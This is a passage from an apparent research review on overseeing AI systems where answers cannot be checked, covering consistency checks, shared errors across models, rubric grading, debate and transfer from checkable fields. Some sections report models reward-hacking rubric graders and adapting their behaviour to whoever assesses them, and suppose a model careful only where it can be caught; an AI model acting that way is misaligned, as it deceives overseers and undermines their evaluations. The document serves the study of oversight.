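A contradiction shows only that at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the contradiction rate is a lower bound on the share of questions with at least one wrong answer, but not on the share of answers that are wrong. If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong at random, one answer will be right and the other wrong in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs, which is more than the error rate. Halving the contradiction rate gives a lower bound on the share of answers that are wrong, which is about 31% for central holdings.

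Liu and colleagues later looked up 300 of these holdings in Westlaw and found only 42 correct, which shows how much the method can miss. The models had contradicted themselves on 185 of the holdings and not on the other 115. Even if all 42 correct holdings were among those 115, at least 73 of them (63%) were wrong. Consistency was a poor sign of accuracy, and the true error rate was well above the contradiction rate, as Dahl and colleagues had warned.

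The figure of 42 in 300 is not an accuracy rate for the models, because Liu and colleagues took one entry per case and favoured entries without a contradiction to get a more balanced dataset. They don't report how the 42 were split between entries with and without a contradiction, so consistent answers may still have been right more often than inconsistent ones. The check also doesn't test the claim that a contradiction proves an error, because they kept only the first answer of each pair. When two answers contradict each other, the first could be right and the second wrong.

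Models that reason before answering may be more likely to repeat their mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger model's wrong answers matched 61% of the time without reasoning and 74% with it. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, but when both answers were wrong, comparing them was less likely to reveal the error.

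### Questions whose answers constrain one another

An overseer can also check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this method to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. In chess, rotating a board that has no pawns doesn't change who is winning. But Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, gave the original and rotated boards evaluations that differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), for 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. People who could never beat Leela can tell that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong. A deliberate search for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random positions is only limited evidence of reliability.

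In a legal test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects and to altered versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the real suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. In a forecasting test, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 11% of pairs. Prompting it to consider the opposite question as well cut this to 3%, but large differences between its answers to reworded questions became more common, rising from 12.5% to 17.3%.

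These models are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on the model. The harder question is whether a consistent forecaster is also an accurate one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared ten consistency checks with forecasters' accuracy on events from mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). One check uses the rule

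P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so on the news questions the less consistent forecasters tended to be slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

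Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. A forecaster can pass a check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% by answering 50% to everything. Consistency is therefore more promising as a held-out measure than as a training reward, since a model could learn to be consistently wrong.

### Agreement between models

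Models often make the same mistakes, so a second model may not catch the first one's errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

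Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to show what determines how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. In their data, choosing a second model from another family helped even less than in this example. The rate at which both models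 accepted a false claim fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different classifier it rose slightly.

Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors without an answer key. They asked two models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the answers alone can't reveal the error, because two models that accept only the true claim would show the same pattern of agreement. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but contradictions could establish only 2% to 11%.

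### Checking an answer piece by piece

An overseer can split an answer into small claims, as the GANDR system does with legal answers, and look up the ones that a record covers. For example, an answer might discuss thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. Thalidomide molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called R and S.

| Claim | How to check it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
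| Thalidomide has the formula C₁₃H₁₀N₂O₄ | Compound database | Right |
| It has an R form and an S form | Compound database | Right |
| Blaschke and colleagues published tests of the separate forms in 1979 | Bibliographic database | Right |
| In rats and mice, they found birth defects only with the S form | Someone reads the paper | Right |
| The pure R form would therefore be safe in pregnancy | No record | Wrong |

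A program that scores only the checkable claims would give this answer 100%. Its conclusion is wrong, though, because the body converts the R form into the S form within hours. The argument depends on the R form staying unchanged, but that assumption is never stated, so checking every sentence would not uncover it.

The overseer can do better by asking what else must be true for the conclusion to follow from the checked claims. In this example, that leads to a question chemists have answered by experiment. For the company with hundreds of pages of files, it might lead to the assumption that no other page matters, which is nearly as hard to check as the original question.

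Even when an answer states every step, it can have a high average score and a weak conclusion. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

Checking the pieces of a claim helps, but it can take many steps. In the first version of Liu and colleagues' test of legal citations, lookups raised GPT-5's recall from 63.1% to 82.8%. GPT-5 took an average of 16.9 steps per excerpt, although half of the excerpts cited no more than two cases. It reached its limit of 30 steps on more than a third of the excerpts, and reaching the limit accounted for a quarter of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues analysed. By comparison, the longest full brief they collected cites cases more than 1,000 times.

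### Asking experts to compare

The quality of a legal memo depends on much more than its citations. Experts can score a memo with a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn or lose points, which is another way of splitting an answer into pieces. They can also choose the better of two memos. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares these methods on 30 legal tasks, such as answering the arguments in an opponent's brief. Fifty-one legal professionals, nearly all practising attorneys, provided 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices between two answers.

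Nobody had a true ranking of the answers, so the researchers made one. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", in six respects, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. They then measured how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match, 0 on average for a random order and −1 for the reverse order.

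| | Choosing between two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per assessment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

The lawyers' rubric scores ranked the three levels only slightly better than chance, even though legal experts had written the rubrics for these tasks. One explanation is that comparing two things is easier than scoring one. Another is that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that they can't easily list in advance.

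But the gap may be smaller for real legal work. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be precise but incomplete, and a rubric might handle such mixtures better. The prompts may also have changed the answers' style in ways that let lawyers rank them without checking the law. When GPT-5.4 compared "excellent" answers with "good" ones, it preferred the "excellent" one only 69 times out of 100. Either the intended order was wrong for some pairs or GPT-5.4 often failed to recognise it.

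Comparisons are also limited for oversight because the better of two answers may be wrong. If both memos rely on an overruled case, the lawyer still has to pick one. A rubric at least records which criteria an answer failed.

Expert time is also expensive. The assessments took 242 hours, worth about $242,000 at the researchers' assumed rate of $1,000 an hour. A model would be much cheaper, but the rankings of the three levels from GPT-5.4's comparisons had an average correlation of only 0.375 with the lawyers' rankings.

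### Waiting for the outcome

Some claims that nobody can check today can be checked later. On forecasting websites such as Metaculus, for example, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, and the outcomes show whose forecasts were better. Because the answers come from the events themselves, this test would still work if AI systems became much better than any human forecaster.

Waiting for a record to settle a claim can take years. Paleka and colleagues created 900 questions about events up to 2028, and until then they can test the answers only for consistency. Developers who need to decide this month whether to rely on a model's advice can't wait that long. They can test the model on past events instead, but only on those that its training data doesn't cover.

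Delay can also bias the score. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether an event will happen within two years, and 30 of the events happen, spread evenly over that time. After one year, about 15 questions have resolved as yes and none as no, because the other events could still happen. A forecaster who always says yes would then have a perfect score. Experimenters can avoid this by scoring only questions whose deadline has passed, as Paleka and colleagues did.

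Forecasting questions with known outcomes are still limited to those that someone could phrase precisely and that resolve soon. Paleka and colleagues took more than 500 resolved questions from two forecasting websites, all with deadlines within the same three and a half months, and kept the 242 that passed checks such as whether the terms were clear. Success on such questions is weaker evidence of good judgment about slow or vaguely defined developments, which may matter more.

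Retractions have the same problems, and there is no deadline by which a flawed paper must be retracted. If journals retracted a tenth of the remaining flawed papers each year, 81% of the flawed papers would still be unretracted after two years. An experimenter who used "not retracted" as a label for good research would mark an overseer wrong for rejecting any of them. Journals are also more likely to investigate papers that somebody has complained about, so the retracted papers are not a random sample of the flawed ones.

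Courts can take even longer. The Supreme Court overruled *Booth* after four years and *Chevron* after forty. Someone who predicted in 1985 that *Chevron* would not last would have looked wrong for most of their career. Researchers also have few such outcomes to learn from, since Dahl and colleagues' set of explicitly overruled Supreme Court decisions has only 279 cases. Ordinary cases are decided sooner, but *JudgmentBench* rejects their results as a measure of a lawyer's work because a strong brief can lose if the facts are against the client.

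Some outcomes never appear in any record. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a suspect kept in jail, since nobody can find out whether they would have committed another crime if released. Suppose an AI system recommends bail for 600 of 1,000 suspects and the courts follow its advice. Later records can show which of the 600 reoffended, but not which of the other 400 would not have reoffended if released. If developers scored the system only on the people it released, it could improve its score by recommending jail in every doubtful case, because no outcome could count against those recommendations.

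## Whether results from checkable domains carry over

Nearly every experiment so far has used questions whose answers somebody already had. For oversight, the results matter mainly if they also hold for questions like the one about the company's files. A model's skill carries over if training on formal proofs also makes it write better legal memos. A reward model carries over if it learned to spot bad proofs and can also spot bad memos. A finding about a method carries over if, for example, debate helps overseers assess memos as well as proofs. Any of these can happen without the others. For instance, a model could write better memos while the proof-trained reward model was unable to tell them from bad ones.

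### Skill learned where answers are known

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in maths had not improved in other fields. The training method best predicted whether gains carried over. Models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse outside maths, while those rewarded through reinforcement learning for correct final answers mostly improved.

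To rule out other causes, Huan and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on the same maths problems.

| Average accuracy | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation of long solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(Their own table prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.) They summarise such results in an index:

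transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks ÷ average relative gain on maths)

On the non-reasoning tasks, the index was +29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for imitation. Most of the +29 comes from one test, CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 28.2% on this test, and without CoQA the index would be about +5. A score of 10% suggests that the untrained model often failed to answer in the expected form, so some of the gain may come from better formatting. On a test of following instructions, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.0%.

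Huan and colleagues attribute the damage from imitation to larger shifts in the model's internal activity. Their figures for the non-reasoning tasks don't fit this explanation well. The imitation model in the table had an average shift of 38.2 and scored 21.1%, while the reinforcement learning model had a similar average shift of 36.9 but scored 53.2%.

The larger limitation for oversight is that every test in the study, including the non-reasoning ones, has an answer key. The results therefore show skill transferring only between checkable tasks.

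In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) included two tests without answer keys, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which an AI grader compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts and varied the prompts and the reward separately. The reward came either from a program that checks the final answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences, without access to correct answers.

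| Training | Maths (MATH500) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Maths training with an answer checker produced 45% of the gain that chat training did on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard, so some skill carries over to open-ended requests. More checkable data doesn't seem to add much, because an existing model trained on 46 times as many questions from many fields scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Chat training also did much better with a second AI grader and with a model twice the size.

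The gap between 29.9% and 61.2% reflects how often the AI grader preferred each model's answers, not how often they were correct. The reward model used in chat training had learned which answers people prefer, so that training partly prepared the model for this kind of test. The maths-trained model's answers may have been as sound but less appealing.

More surprisingly, chat training raised maths scores (first column) about as much as maths training did, although none of its rewards depended on a correct answer. This fits the sceptics' view that such training mainly brings out ability a model already has. If the sceptics are right, "transfer" is a misleading name for some of these gains, since quite different rewards would also have produced them.

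The form of the answers matters too. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about the same topics in different formats. Multiple choice is the easiest format to check, but the model trained on it scored 34.7% on a multiple-choice test, while a model trained to write out equations, matrices and other mathematical objects scored 45.5%. They suspect that multiple-choice training rewards working backwards from the options, a habit that doesn't help when a question has no options.

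Other work also suggests skill transfers unevenly between tasks. Tu and colleagues cite a comparison in which performance on logic, simulation and table problems improved substantially only when training included problems of the same type. They also cite a test in which models that had learned to follow a small set of checkable instructions struggled with 58 unfamiliar ones, though training with verifiable rewards helped with those too.

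### Checkers outside their own field

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a reward model to tell right maths solutions from wrong ones, and used it to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on maths problems without reference answers. The small model's average on five maths competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%, and its score on physics problems rose from 15.6% to 18.8%. The reward model graded only maths, so the physics gain came from the small model's skill carrying over and isn't evidence that a maths checker works in physics.

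The same work reports a gain on open-ended requests, from 37.5% to 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, but that experiment did not use the maths-trained reward model either. Instead, an ordinary copy of Qwen3-1.7B compared pairs of answers to chat requests, and the researchers left training a specialised grader to future work.

Direct tests of checkers give mixed results. *VersaPRM* (2025) and *ContextPRM* (2025) both study process reward models, which score an answer step by step. *VersaPRM* examines the limitations of maths-trained models on college-level questions in 14 subjects, and *ContextPRM* reports that earlier models struggled outside maths. *ContextPRM* improved accuracy in non-mathematical subjects by training the checker on whether each step follows coherently from the ones before. This is useful for oversight but also a little worrying, because a persuasive wrong answer is usually coherent.

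*GPRM* (2026) is more encouraging. Its 4-billion-parameter checker for mathematical reasoning scored 0.71 on maths, 0.67 on questions from many subjects, 0.65 on code and 0.58 on graduate-level science. Much larger reward models in the same comparison scored between 0.53 and 0.59 on those science questions, so the checker's lower score there may reflect how hard the questions are to grade rather than a failure to carry over.

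Advice about how to build a checker may also fail to carry over. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether checkers do better when they score each step rather than the whole answer, and when they write out their reasoning rather than only return a number. In maths, both helped. Across 14 subjects, checkers that wrote out their reasoning about the whole answer did best overall, and those that wrote out a verdict on each step were no longer competitive.

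Lee and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that people labelled the steps in the maths data, while a language model labelled those in the other subjects and made mistakes. The second is that answers in the harder subjects were longer. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, a correct 10-step answer passes about 90% of the time and a correct 50-step answer about 61%. A checker that stops at the first mistake also rejects an answer that later corrects it.

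A checker can even fail on a new type of answer within its own field. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three checkers. On problems with mostly numerical answers, the choice of checker hardly mattered, and the trained models averaged 28.7% to 30.5% across a set of benchmarks. On problems whose answers were equations or matrices, using GPT-OSS-120B as the checker raised the average from 13.3% to 31.8%, while using a smaller model, general-verifier, lowered it to 9.5%.

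On a set of 168 difficult cases, general-verifier agreed with human labels 82.7% of the time and a rule-based program only 6% of the time, yet training with the program raised the average to 16.3%. The comparison is unfair to the program, because the researchers picked cases in which it disagreed with OpenAI's o3, a much better checker. Still, a checker's accuracy on a fixed test is evidently a poor guide to what happens when a model trains against it.

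### Rubrics in place of answer keys

When a task has no reference answer, a language model can grade responses against a rubric, and the score becomes the reward. This extends reinforcement learning to fields such as medicine and writing, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader.

Researchers look for reward hacking with a second grader that isn't used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and requires all three to agree. The panel's members each matched human graders in medicine and science about as well as people match each other, with macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training grader and a stronger one from another model family grade the model's answers every 20 training steps, and treats a widening gap between their scores as the sign of reward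 hacking. It argues that a fixed bias in either grader can't make the gap widen.

That is true, but the effect of a bias can change during training. If both graders favour confident prose and the model's answers become more confident, both scores will rise and the gap between them will stay small, even if the answers are no better.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested rubrics from eleven automatic generators. In 8% to 26% of cases, a rubric rewarded an answer that broke a rule of the task over an honest one. Rubrics that stated the rule faithfully did this in none of 45 cases, but writing such a rubric requires already knowing the rule. The measured rate also varied from 33% to 76% for the same attacks and scores, depending on how the researchers verified the violations.

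There are positive results too. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries and had two outside graders assess the resulting answers. Both graders ranked every rubric-trained version above one rewarded only for retrieval. They disagreed on about 12% of items, so their judgments were not identical. *ARES* (2026) compared rewards on the same data. Training with rubrics written for each question led to an average score of 52.7, compared with 49.5 for training with a grader that had no rubric or reference answer. On HealthBench, a medical test, comparison with a reference answer worked best, so having a known answer still helped there.

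*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that two rubric-based methods each gained about seven points on graduate-level science questions, which have an answer key and were outside the methods' training domain. In most of the other rubric studies, another language model does the final scoring, and models tend to share mistakes.

### Debates in which neither side is known to be right

Evidence for debate as an oversight method comes almost entirely from questions with known answers. One exception is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which tested debate on 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas such as whether to break a promise or the law. Four models debated in pairs, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the overseer.

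When no side is known to be right, nobody can compute the overseer's accuracy, the agent score difference or the share of the gap recovered. Carro and colleagues instead asked whether models argue better for what they believe. They took a model's belief to be the answer it gave most often in five attempts. They dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently when the wording changed, which removed more than half of the original 300.

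All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own belief. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the premise of debate that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the overseer, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shares many of the debaters' moral opinions, so a debater defending its own belief is often arguing for what the overseer already thinks. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. This result fits the shared-opinions explanation better than the idea that models argue badly for what they don't believe.

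Across repeated debates on a question, the overseer chose the same side about 85% of the time, regardless of who was arguing. In consultancy, the figure was 78%. With an answer key, researchers could find out whether the overseer was consistently judging well or ignoring the arguments. Carro and colleagues suspect that the overseer's prior beliefs played a substantial part, but they can't confirm this from the debates alone.

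Researchers can find some faults in debate without an answer key. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. Having the last word probably helped, but the experiment's design may also have contributed. The model that chose its side often went against its own belief and picked the side that suited a description of the overseer. If that model also spoke first, the second speaker often had the more popular position.

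An experimenter can test for such faults on any question by swapping the speakers, changing their order or rewording the question, but a verdict that passes these checks may still be wrong.

### Methods developed on a scored problem

Researchers can also develop a method on tasks where a program scores every attempt, then try it on tasks that are harder to score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weak model's supervision. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days on the problem and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents recovered 0.97 on the same dataset.

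Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code. Another of the agents' methods worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse on code. Wen and colleagues allowed some settings to be retuned on the new datasets, which would be hard to do in a field without known answers.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production system and data about which chat answers were more helpful. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect that they extracted too little information from the model, so the method may have failed because of how they implemented it. But they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the dataset and models the agents used to find them.

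The agents found many such features. In maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In code, the agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right. Wen and colleagues chose test problems unlike the training problems, but these shortcuts still worked because both sets had the same quirks. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets. A bibliographic database or a court register also has quirks, such as an excess of popular items, and two samples from the same database or register will share them.

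*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) goes furthest towards tasks without known answers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and their attempts were scored on benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents had not used, in models up to 4.7 times larger, and in open-ended audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor probes a model over several turns.

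This is good evidence that a method developed against automatic scores can work in conversations with no answer key. But the evidence is limited to misbehaviour that was already "well-characterized", as the title says. Researchers knew what deception and sycophancy look like and had benchmarks for them, and a language model still has to recognise the misbehaviour in an audit.

### Arguments for and against

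The best reason to expect results to carry over is that models make the same kinds of mistake in many fields. They have invented court cases, scientific papers and software packages, and this tendency doesn't obviously depend on whether a database exists to expose it. Overseers also have tendencies that seem independent of the subject, such as deferring to a lone adviser. A method that addresses the underlying tendency should also work where no record exists.

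Similar mistakes can have different causes and need different remedies. In the HalluHard experiments, web search eliminated most of GPT-5.2's bad references but hardly any of its unsupported claims.

People who doubt that results carry over point out that checkable questions are a selected sample. Suppose 40% of a system's errors are in claims that a record covers, and overseers using some method catch 80% of those. They catch 32% of all errors if they miss all the errors outside the record, and 92% if they catch all the errors outside it. More data from the record can make the 80% estimate more precise, but the range stays 60 points wide.

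*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that you can't directly measure how well training generalises to a task if you can't evaluate performance on that task. Models have become good at writing, which has no answer key, but the paper attributes this to people's ability to readily tell good writing from bad, which provides a reliable reward. Success at writing therefore shows little about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

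The best reply is that records contain both easy and hard questions, so researchers can measure how a method's success changes with difficulty. If the method works as well on obscure entries as on popular ones, and as well at judging whether a source supports a claim as at checking that the source exists, it is more plausible that it will also work on questions records can't settle. If its success falls steadily as questions get harder, researchers can at least expect it to fall further on those questions. The order of difficulty isn't always the expected one, though, as GPT-5's trouble with page numbers in legal briefs showed.

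Errors in checkable fields may also be easier to locate. A critic can point to a wrong formula or an overruled case, while the error in a strategic plan may be a consideration that nobody thought of. This difference could matter a great deal for debate, which seems to need a specific objection that the overseer can check. Experimenters can respond by using records to create errors of omission. For example, they could take a correct answer about a filing deadline, delete the exception for federal agencies, and test whether overseers notice the omission.

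A third worry is that a model may behave differently where someone can catch it. Even a model that isn't scheming could do this, since one trained against a citation checker may have learned to be careful only with citations. Carro and colleagues' debaters changed sides after reading a description of the overseer, so models do adapt to whoever will assess them.

Experimenters can partly test whether a model is more accurate when it recognises that its answers can be checked. They can ask about entries it can't recognise as checkable, such as those in a private database. If the model is as accurate on these as on similar public questions, there is less reason to worry. But a question about a company's motives doesn't look like a database query, and a model might answer it differently for that reason alone.

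### Training on three fields and testing on the fourth

The four fields in the earlier sections allow a more direct test. Researchers could train a model on mathematics, chemistry and scholarly citations, then test it on law without any legal training examples. A second copy, trained on law, would show how much improvement was possible:

share carried over = (trained on the other three − untrained) ÷ (trained on law − untrained)

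If the untrained model scored 40%, the model trained on the other fields 52% and the one trained on law 64%, training on the other fields would produce 0.5 of the gain from training on law. The researchers would then leave out each of the other fields in turn. They could test a reward model the same way. For an oversight method, they would choose the prompts and the number of debate rounds using three fields and apply them unchanged to the fourth, because someone who uses the method where no answers exist can't retune it.

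*ContextPRM* uses a related design, training a separate checker on each subject and testing it on all the others. The resulting grid of scores can show which field is responsible for a gain. For instance, if the three-field model improved at law, the grid might show that practice with scholarly citations accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

However, fields differ in more than their subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* covers four domains. Its science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the rubrics for the other three domains have 27 to 32 criteria, all with positive weights. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the domain from that of the rubric. The difference between Lean and a citator is far greater. Researchers could reduce it by first testing the same level of claim in each field, such as whether a source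 exists, before testing whether the source supports what it is cited for.

Four fields is also a very small sample. If transfer were equally likely to help or harm in each, and the results were independent, all four would be positive by chance one time in 16. And leaving law out of the final training doesn't remove the legal texts the model read earlier.

### Removing parts of a record

In a second test, researchers would run an oversight experiment using a full record and note its conclusion, such as "debate beats consultancy by at least five points". They would then repeat the analysis with a tenth of the entries removed, then a quarter, then half. This would show how much of a record can be missing before the analysis gives the wrong conclusion.

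Ovcharov scored the same legal answers against two records, which was unintentionally a test of this kind, and the poorer record failed badly. His later simulation removed citations at random, but a more realistic test would remove everything from one court, one decade or one publisher.

One can also remove a level of claim from the check. In Fan and colleagues' HalluHard experiments on research questions, this would hide a large difference between two models. If a checker tests only whether the references are correct, GPT-5.2 with web search fails on 6.4% of claims and Claude Opus 4.5 on 7.0%. If it also tests whether each source supports the claim, the failure rates are 52.6% and 29.6%.

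A researcher who found that conclusions survived both kinds of removal would have some reason to trust results from a sparse record. That finding wouldn't be evidence about questions that never had a record, because the researcher hid only entries that an institution had been able to settle and had thought worth settling. Other questions may be missing from every record because nobody can agree on what would settle them, and deleting entries can't reproduce that disagreement.

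Cases whose outcome was still unknown when the records were written are a little closer to questions that can't be checked. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests using research projects that finished after a model's training data ended. Researchers could give a model and its overseers the notes from halfway through a project, when nobody knew how it would turn out, and score their judgements against the eventual result. Legal disputes that courts have not yet decided would serve the same purpose. But researchers can score only the projects that reach a clear result and the disputes that reach a judgment, and most companies' files never come before a court.
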